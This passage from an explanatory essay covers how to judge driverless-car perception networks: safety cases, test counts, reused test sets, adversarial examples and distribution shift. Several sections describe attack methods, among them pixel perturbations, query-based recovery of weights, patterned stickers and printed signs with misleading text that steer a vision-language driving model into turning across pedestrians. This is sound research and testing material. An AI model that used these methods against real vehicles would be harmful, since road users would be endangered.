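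The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it only the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. About 40% of the hazards it listed were still open, and another 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

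In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook other evidence. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. The danger of this bias is at least as great for perception networks, because a developer can choose which tests to report, which situations to leave out of the design domain and which errors to call independent.

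Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod accident shows what happens when one is done badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and write them with the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method builds in Leveson's advice by requiring the writers of a safety case to search for reasons why each claim might be false, record them and answer them.

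A fixed test would not remove the need for judgement either, since somebody has to choose the test, and developers can train a network to pass it. With a written argument, an outsider can at least see what to check. The railway study states its assumption of independence, so a sceptical assessor can put in a figure of 15% and find that the train misses its target. But this helps only if the assessor has the expertise to question the argument, access to the data behind it, and the power to refuse approval.

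## Whether the size of the input space limits what tests can show

To question a manufacturer's test results, an assessor has to know how many tests a claim requires. For claim (b), a bound on the failure rate, that number depends on how low the bound is, not on how many images are possible.

### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on a fraction p of the images it meets in use, and a tester draws images at random from the same mixture. Each image passes with probability 1 − p, so n images all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence level C that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs this probability to be at most 1 − C. At C = 95%, a detector with a failure rate of p or worse would then pass the whole test at most one time in twenty. Solving for n gives

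n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence the tester therefore needs about 3/p images without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence the tester needs about 4.6/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 images at 95% confidence. For the same failure rate in software that acts on demand, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists rounded figures of 30,000 tests at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

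The formula does not include the number of possible images. If a detector can receive only a million different images, all equally common, and fails on 100 of them, a random draw finds a failure with probability 1/10,000. The probability is the same for a detector that can receive all 10^362,508 possible images of the usual size, all equally common, and fails on 10^362,504 of them. So 30,000 random draws are equally likely to find a failure in either detector.

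The randomness comes from the choice of images, since the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program as a fixed table that marks every possible input as right or wrong. The failure probability is the share of wrong entries, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

Dijkstra's objection to claim (a) still stands, because a detector that passes 30,000 images may fail on an astronomical number of others.

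Real detectors also fail some tests, and the method can allow for that. At 95% confidence, a tester who sees one failure needs about 4.7/p images in total, and one who sees five needs about 10.5/p. SMIRK's test images are not a random sample from real roads, but if they were, its 165 misses in 92,592 images would support a claim that its miss rate is below about 0.2%.

### Why the number of weights does not matter either

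The same formula holds regardless of how many weights the network has. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes using a test set as the most common way to bound a deep network's error.

Many theoretical bounds do depend on a network's size, but they rely on the training images, which developers have already used to choose the weights. Suppose training selects one of M possible networks. Any network with a failure rate above p gets all n training images right with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one such network does so is therefore at most M(1 − p)^n. Keeping this below 5% takes about

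n = (ln M + 3) / p

training images. SMIRK's 7.5 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow 2^240,000,000 different networks, so ln M is about 166 million. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in this way would take about 1.7 trillion training images. With a fresh test set the tester examines a single network, so M is 1, ln M is 0, and 30,000 images are enough.

More refined theory replaces the count of networks with a measure of their flexibility, called the VC dimension. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a bound on this measure that grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) explains that such theory gives no useful limit on the error until there are at least as many training examples as weights. That paper obtains meaningful bounds from much less data, but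 for networks with random variation in their weights. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) still describes many known bounds as very weak or empty, and adds that data kept out of training can always provide a bound.

### What happens when developers reuse a test set

M is 1 only if the test images played no part in choosing the network. Suppose a company has 100 candidate networks that each fail on 1 image in 10,000, and their failures are unrelated. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 images, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the company releases a network that passed, its perfect score is no evidence that it is better than the others. A company that fixes its list of candidates before the test can correct for this by setting M to 100, which raises the number of images required to about 76,000.

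The correction is harder if developers use the results to decide how to train the next network. Even if the images stay secret, developers learn something about them from the scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyses how large a test set must be to stay reliable over k rounds of this. The required size grows with log k if there is one overall score and the organisers announce only clear new records, but it can grow with √k if there are enough separate scores that developers can weight as they like. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Perception networks usually have many scores, such as separate ones for pedestrians and cyclists by day and by night.

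Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a combination that appeared better. When the feedback covered several tasks, this combination ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When the feedback showed only new records in the overall score, the same thing happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

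Some evidence suggests that tuning on the test set usually inflates scores only mildly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including recognising small photographs. In each run they tried 30 settings and picked the best twice, once using separate validation data and once using the test set. Picking on the test set inflated the scores, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

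This is reassuring for ranking networks, but much less so for bounding rare failures. An inflation of 0.1 percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a ranking, yet it is ten times the failure rate in the example above. For a safety claim, it is wiser to keep a test set that developers use only once.

### Rare failures and very long tests

At SMIRK's ten images a second, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 images means a failure about every 17 minutes, which is not low for a car. Many of these failures would be harmless, but to support a claim about fatal errors, testers have to rule out far rarer events, and the length of the test grows in proportion to the rarity of the event.

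In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. If the software handles ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the tolerated failure probability per input is 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

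They found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input. Such a system has far fewer chances to make an error in ten hours, so a higher risk of error per input can be acceptable. Testers can also run the inputs one after another, without the long gaps between them. The table shows the expected test time for the same target of 10⁻⁹ if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
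|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer over each input and somebody has to check each answer. They also pointed out that a flight-control system cannot be slowed down to make it testable. A driverless car has the same problem. An emergency-braking system like SMIRK fits the exception better, but each test would have to be a complete encounter with a pedestrian, which takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

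Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The system had run almost twelve times as long by its 130th failure as by its 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Hoare's two kinds of bug would produce this pattern.

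### How many miles a driverless car would need

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free formula to cars. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

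That is the best case, because even a car as safe as a human driver would probably cause some deaths over such a distance. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. Chance makes a count of x deaths vary by about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 96. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

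Showing that the car is safer than a human driver takes even more miles. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the makers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a difference at 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

| What the makers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
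|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than this, after a test with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are common enough that measuring their rates takes a manageable amount of test driving. A low crash rate is also some evidence of a low death rate, but how much depends on the proportion of crashes that kill someone, which may differ between driverless cars and human drivers.

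The time a fleet needs to drive a given distance depends on its size. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called RAND's estimate that its fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND's question was whether to allow a vehicle into mass use in the first place. Driverless cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, but this is evidence about cars already on the road, and a regulator still has to decide on a new model before it has driven that far.

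### Successive images are not separate tests

A camera that takes ten images a second records 30,000 in 50 minutes, but one uneventful drive of that length does not show that a detector fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat, it will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later, and if it detects her once, it will probably keep detecting her. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate passes, which is correct only if the results are independent.

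Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a network that detects cars with a laser sensor. They wanted, on average, no more than 1% of the accepted detections in each frame to be wrong. This requires at least 299 independent tests to choose a threshold for rejecting doubtful detections, and another 368 to check it. They used validation data from two standard collections, KITTI and nuScenes. The nuScenes data contain 6,019 frames, but these come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. KITTI's 3,769 frames come from 45 drives.

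One study tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, still met error limits under another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when each frame counted as an independent sample, but only five did when each whole recording counted as one sample, all at an error limit of 10%. Neither collection of recordings was large enough to show that a threshold met the 1% limit under any condition.

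Treating a whole recording as one test discards some information, since a car can pass several unrelated hazards in 20 seconds. It can also overstate the number of independent tests, because several nuScenes scenes may come from the same vehicle on the same day. Patel and Jung nevertheless recommend this method unless the testers can show that the frames are independent. A developer can then work out before filming how many separate recordings each condition requires.

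### What earlier evidence can add

The RAND figures treat miles driven as the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini instead used Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability that the assessor assigns before the test and updates it with the results. For an assessor who begins with no knowledge at all, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t with probability

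t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of running for another t₀ without failure is therefore only 50%. For a 90% chance, t can be no more than a ninth of t₀. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Prior evidence can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version of this reasoning called conservative Bayesian inference. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible death rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Their assessor states only a probability θ that the car has reached some ambitious goal, such as a death rate ε a hundredth of the human rate p. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs compatible with that statement. When the test produces no deaths, the worst case is that the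 rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise just above p. The first kind of car survives n miles with probability of about e^(−εn), and the second with probability of about e^(−pn). Bayes' rule then gives the number of miles needed for a final confidence of C:

n ≈ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε).

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles to become 95% sure. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million miles, and one who is 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs none.

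The saving depends on how well the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A perception network on its own has little that can be verified this way. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a short test adds little support to a very strong claim. To claim even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, an assessor must have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. Strigini still held this view in 2025, writing that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

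### When more successful tests reduce confidence

Bayesian calculations also usually assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this. They considered a system that acts on demand, like a reactor's protection system, with a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Their assessor saw a 5% chance that successive results tend to be alike and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate.

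At first, confidence rose with each successful test almost as fast as under full independence. It then levelled off and, after very many successes, fell towards zero. An assessor who assumed independence would have become almost certain that the system met its target.

Comparing two explanations for a long run of passes shows why the fall occurs. In the first, the system fails once in 20,000 demands and the tests are independent. The chance of 30,000 passes is then 22%, and the chance of 300,000 is about 3 in 10 million. In the second, the system misses its target, but the tests are so alike that it passes either all of them or none. The chance of passing all of them stays close to 100%, however many tests there are. The longer the perfect run, the more likely the second explanation becomes relative to the first.

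Salako and Zhao say this could happen in practice if the tests are unusually easy or the oracle fails to notice errors. Doubts about alternating results made no noticeable difference, so assessors should focus on ruling out the kind of similarity that makes passes cluster, which extra tests of the same kind cannot do. For a perception network, an assessor could check where and when the images were taken and have a second team label a sample of them.

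### Assumptions behind the figures

The failure-free formula also requires the test inputs to follow the operational profile, the mixture of inputs the system receives in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two mixtures must be identical, and illustrate why with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. The supplier's records show no use of this mode, but a new customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination of inputs that activates it, and the software then stops doing its job. For images, a small mismatch need not be serious. If no kind of image is more than twice as common on the road as in the test, the failure rate on the road is at most twice the tested rate, but a test that contains no snow sets no limit on failures in snow.

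The oracle has to detect every failure. If it detects a random 90% of them, the tester can compensate with about 11% more images. But if the people who label the images overlook the same dim figures as the network, no number of images will reveal those errors.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Strigini accepts that this is normally wrong for cars, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows when a claim would be too strong even under ideal conditions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simple backup system might keep a car's overall accident rate roughly constant while the network changes. They also calculated how much more driving an update would require if the first version had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles to regain 95% confidence. One who is only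 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the original reasons for confidence applied to the first version. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would take about ten months to drive 19 million miles and almost eight years to drive 170 million, so a developer who retrains the network every few months would never finish testing the current version.

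## Whether networks fail at inputs that ordinary tests miss

A network can fail on images that are extremely close to ordinary photographs but that a camera would almost never record by chance, so these errors hardly affect its failure rate. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used the network's weights to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every picture and every network they tried. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was hardly visible, at about 0.65% of the brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps in a digital colour value.

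Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In tests on handwritten digits, a network still got 51% right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they had not been made for, with the share ranging from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

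### How tiny changes add up

The usual explanation for such failures comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It applies even to a model that is just a weighted sum of many inputs.

Consider a detector that multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a picture by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. A positive total means "pedestrian". The colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and one picture of a pedestrian scores 2. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a negative weight by one step and lowers every value with a positive weight by one step. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but together they lower it by

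150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9.

The score falls from 2 to −3.9, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. Changing just over 51,000 of the values would have been enough to cause this failure.

If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 0.015. The change in the score from an attack grows with the number of colour values, while the change from random flips grows only with the square root of that number, so larger pictures give the attacker a greater advantage.

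A real network behaves like a weighted sum as long as no neuron switches on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. They changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph by altering each colour value by roughly the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, not the small pockets scattered among normal images that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured. When they moved an image of a digit steadily further in the attack direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, so the direction mattered more than the exact point. This also explains why an example made for one network can fool another, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016)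 supports this view by showing that a single, barely visible pattern can make a network mislabel most of the natural images it is added to. Such patterns also worked well on other networks.

These shared weaknesses make redundancy less effective. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. The combination was wrong on 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve networks and on 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one of them.

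### The chance of hitting a rare failure

The failure-free formula also gives the chance of finding such inputs by luck. If they have a total probability m under the operational profile, n random tests include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − m)^n,

which is about nm when nm is small. If m is one in a billion, a test of 30,000 images has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of finding a failure. To have an even chance, the tester would need about 690 million images.

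For adversarial examples, m can be far smaller. If a coin flip decides the direction of each one-step change, the chance that the changes lower the linear detector's score by 2 is less than 1 in 10^3,700, but an attacker can find changes that do so with a single calculation.

A network can therefore satisfy claim (b), a low failure rate in normal use, but not claim (d), that no attacker can cause a failure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks, includes an ordinary network for comparison. That network correctly labels 94.78% of the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, but 0.00% when a standard set of attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A test on randomly chosen photographs would correctly estimate its everyday error rate at about 5% but would not reveal its failure under attack.

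The two claims are partly linked, because an attacker's images become part of the operational profile once they are on the road. If one sign in a million carried an attack that always worked, the network would misread one more sign per million. Testers cannot measure the share of altered signs in advance, since it depends on what people decide to do. A single altered billboard could also affect every passing car that runs the same network, so such failures may come in clusters.

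### Finding failures with queries alone

An attacker does not always need the weights. In the linear example, a tester who sees only the score can change one colour value at a time and note whether the score rises or falls. After 150,529 queries, including one for the original picture, the tester knows the sign of every weight. At SMIRK's ten images a second, this takes a little over four hours. The method requires a very precise score, and a deep network is harder to search, but in both cases the tester can use earlier scores to choose the next input, which random testing does not do.

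RobustBench's standard test includes white-box attacks and attacks that rely on queries. An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different network that they can inspect, then try it on the target.

Black-box testing can therefore refute claim (d) as well as (a), but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Earlier testers of defended networks had mostly not searched hard enough. Four defences on RobustBench's early list, all from published papers, scored below 2% under the standard attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks with these attacks and found that most of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

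### Altered signs on real roads

In the physical world, an attacker cannot adjust individual pixels, and any pattern they use has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and despite camera noise. But the pattern can be much more visible than a digital change, because few passers-by would suspect a sticker or an advertisement. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use altered signs, lasers and shadows. Attackers carried out some of these using the network's weights and others without any access to its internals.

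*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Printed signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

In later tests on more cars, attacks meant to hide a sign from the car usually failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, first reproduced three published attacks on academic networks, with success rates close to or above the original ones, so the later failures were probably not due to poor copies. They then tried the attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, but worked every time in the other two.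 The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think one likely reason is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has driven past it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the car has a chance to detect it. If there are ten such chances and the attack has a 90% probability of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it hides the sign completely only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the weights.

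By contrast, memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. An attack with ten chances and a 10% probability of success at each works 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of the time.

A newer attack of this kind did much better on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image-generating model to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to the network. The patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles and lighting conditions. On the commercial systems of two leading car brands, which the researchers could test only from outside, they succeeded 97% of the time. The weak results of 2024 came from older attacks with a harder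 goal, so they do not show that production cars resist attacks in general.

### From a fooled network to a dangerous manoeuvre

Like other network errors, those caused by an attack may not change what the vehicle does. Shen, Wang and colleagues stress this in *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacks against automated driving. Wang et al. (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested representative attacks that hide stop signs and found that none had any effect at the level of the whole driving system. The attacks' designers had ignored how the car moves and how the sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. An attack redesigned to account for both raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%.

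An attack can make the network miss or misread more than 70% of objects and still fail in the complete system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) therefore recommends testing on real hardware, with the car's movements changing what its camera records.

Whether an attack works also depends on the attacker's aim. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used a simulator to test attacks on complete driving programs. Attacks that made the car stop for no reason often worked on several programs, whereas attacks with other aims had to be tailored more to each one. In some designs, other modules can override a steering command from a fooled network. In simulation, the patterns designed by Ma and colleagues caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never did.

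In some newer driving systems, a single network turns camera images directly into a planned path, which leaves fewer separate modules that could catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on planners of this type using a benchmark of driving scenarios. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On the one driving log reported in detail, the attack never sent the car off the road or the wrong way down a lane, so the main danger was hitting something ahead. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a physical test vehicle instructed to drive straight instead followed a whole sequence of left and right turns set by the attackers' patterns, in both test environments.

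These studies used test vehicles, not robotaxis on public roads. Attacks can also work less well outside simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model car. The pattern fooled the networks 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the network's design. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not exactly match the real ones.

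Other sensors also have weaknesses. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes experiments with ground vehicles that find their position by laser scanning. Interfering with the laser measurements caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three positioning methods tested. Some cars judge distance by comparing images from two cameras. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns can make such systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle. A second sensor still helps, since an attacker has to fool both at once, but its designers cannot assume that it is immune.

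### How well trained resistance works

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the network during training and teach it the right answers. In the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, again showing that random variations reveal little. Without adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would have missed most of them.

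Progress since then has been steady but incomplete. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, the best accuracy under attack rose from about 44% for a well-known 2018 method to 66% in 2020 and 75% in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 networks on RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most attack-resistant network for each of three image collections.

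| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 categories) | 8 steps of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 categories) | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (ordinary photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

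On ImageNet, the best attack-resistant network mislabels about 21 of every 100 photographs without any attack, and attacks make it mislabel another 17. Ordinary networks are more accurate when there is no attack, partly because their designs differ. But when Bunzel compared networks of exactly the same design, the resistant ones were still less accurate on unattacked images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 14 points on CIFAR-100.

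Because of this loss of accuracy, adversarial training may not be worthwhile for a car that rarely meets an attacker. It reduces failures of type (d) but may increase the everyday errors that determine (b). However, image classifiers are only a rough guide to pedestrian detectors, and the loss might be different for a task with fewer categories.

The percentages measured under attack also apply only to the kind of change the testers allowed. A network trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bright sticker. *Auto-ART* cites a study that tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 networks and found that their worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Attackers can choose the type of attack, so worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure for (d).

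### Models that read signs

Some researchers now build driving systems on vision-language models, which process both images and text. Knowledge of the world might help such a model distinguish a strange pattern on a wall from a stop sign. But its ability to process text also gives attackers a new way to try to cause errors.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes tests by Burbano and colleagues, who placed signs with misleading text in the camera's view. The researchers used a language model to improve the wording step by step, without access to the target's software. Against DriveLM, a vision-language driving model, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time. In one example, the model normally braked for pedestrians, but with the sign in view it selected a left turn across their path, even though it still recognised them. In another test, a simulated drone selected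 a crowded roof for landing instead of an empty one 68.1% of the time.

The driving experiments used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail (2026) writes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that the danger does not necessarily apply to existing vehicles yet. Ismail still finds this attack more alarming than a hidden stop sign. A car that misses a stop sign can still detect crossing traffic and brake, whereas these signs caused the model to ignore hazards it had detected.

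These results do not show whether vision-language models resist faint pixel changes better than ordinary networks do. But a perception test would have missed this failure, because the model detected the pedestrians correctly and then made the wrong decision.

### Whether the attacks matter outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a road accident caused by an adversarial example. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that people generally assume nobody caused the known incidents with vision systems on purpose. Many engineers regard adversarial examples as a performance problem rather than a security one, and conventional security holes seem to be more common in practice. The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because an investigator might not recognise an attack that looks like graffiti, and there have been few driverless cars to attack for most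 of the period.

Some critics think researchers give hypothetical attackers too many advantages. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects to the common assumption that an attacker has direct and unrestricted access to the network, and recommends ordinary security measures to prevent such access. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, in situations where it was unclear who else would want to. An attacker may also have easier methods than fooling the network, such as removing a stop sign to cause a crash at a junction.

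The objection about access is convincing for attacks on data inside a computer, but much less so for road signs, which anyone can put in front of a camera. Achieving the 97% success rate on commercial cars required no access to the software. The question of motive is harder to settle. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mentions low numbers of security incidents but also reports of real attempts to evade AI systems. Spammers have an obvious reason to fool a filter every day, whereas few people gain anything from making a stranger's car misread a sign. More people could have a motive if driverless lorries carried valuable goods.

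Other researchers consider adversarial examples important even if nobody attacks a car, because they suggest that networks rely on the wrong features. On this view, a network that stops detecting a pedestrian after an invisible change never really recognised a person. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such networks to a "Potemkin village" because they work on naturally occurring images but fail on others. If so, natural changes such as fog might expose the same weakness.

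The evidence for this is mixed. The linear detector could be fooled even if all its weights were sensible, because it adds up many small contributions. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that some adversarial changes are meaningful to people. Averaging the changes computed for many different networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. This suggests that networks use some of the same features as people, along with others that people ignore, though the paper does not rule out other causes.

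Some weaknesses appear without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles affect driver-assistance systems. Unlike an adversarial pattern, a police car at the roadside is part of normal traffic, so its probability m is far from zero. Ordinary tests can therefore find the problem if they include such scenes.

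## Whether test conditions stand for conditions of use

A test without police cars cannot show how their flashing lights affect a detector. More generally, a bound on the failure rate holds only for the operational profile, or mixture of inputs, that the testers sampled. A difference between that mixture and the one in use is called distribution shift.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 0.5% of images taken in clear weather and 50% of images taken in snow. If 1% of the test images show snow, the test error is

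0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1%.

In a winter week when 40% of the images show snow, the same network has an error rate of 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.3%. A larger test with the original test's share of snow images would only have measured the 1% error rate more precisely.

Testers who had recorded the weather for each image could have predicted the 20.3% error before winter by weighting the error in each condition by its expected share of winter images. They could not do this for a condition nobody thought to record, such as wet snow stuck to the camera.

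### How far accuracy fell on new photographs

In 2019, several groups measured how well image classifiers perform under such shifts. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the mildest test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a second test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave online workers the original instructions for checking the labels. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs.

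| Network | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, an early deep network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
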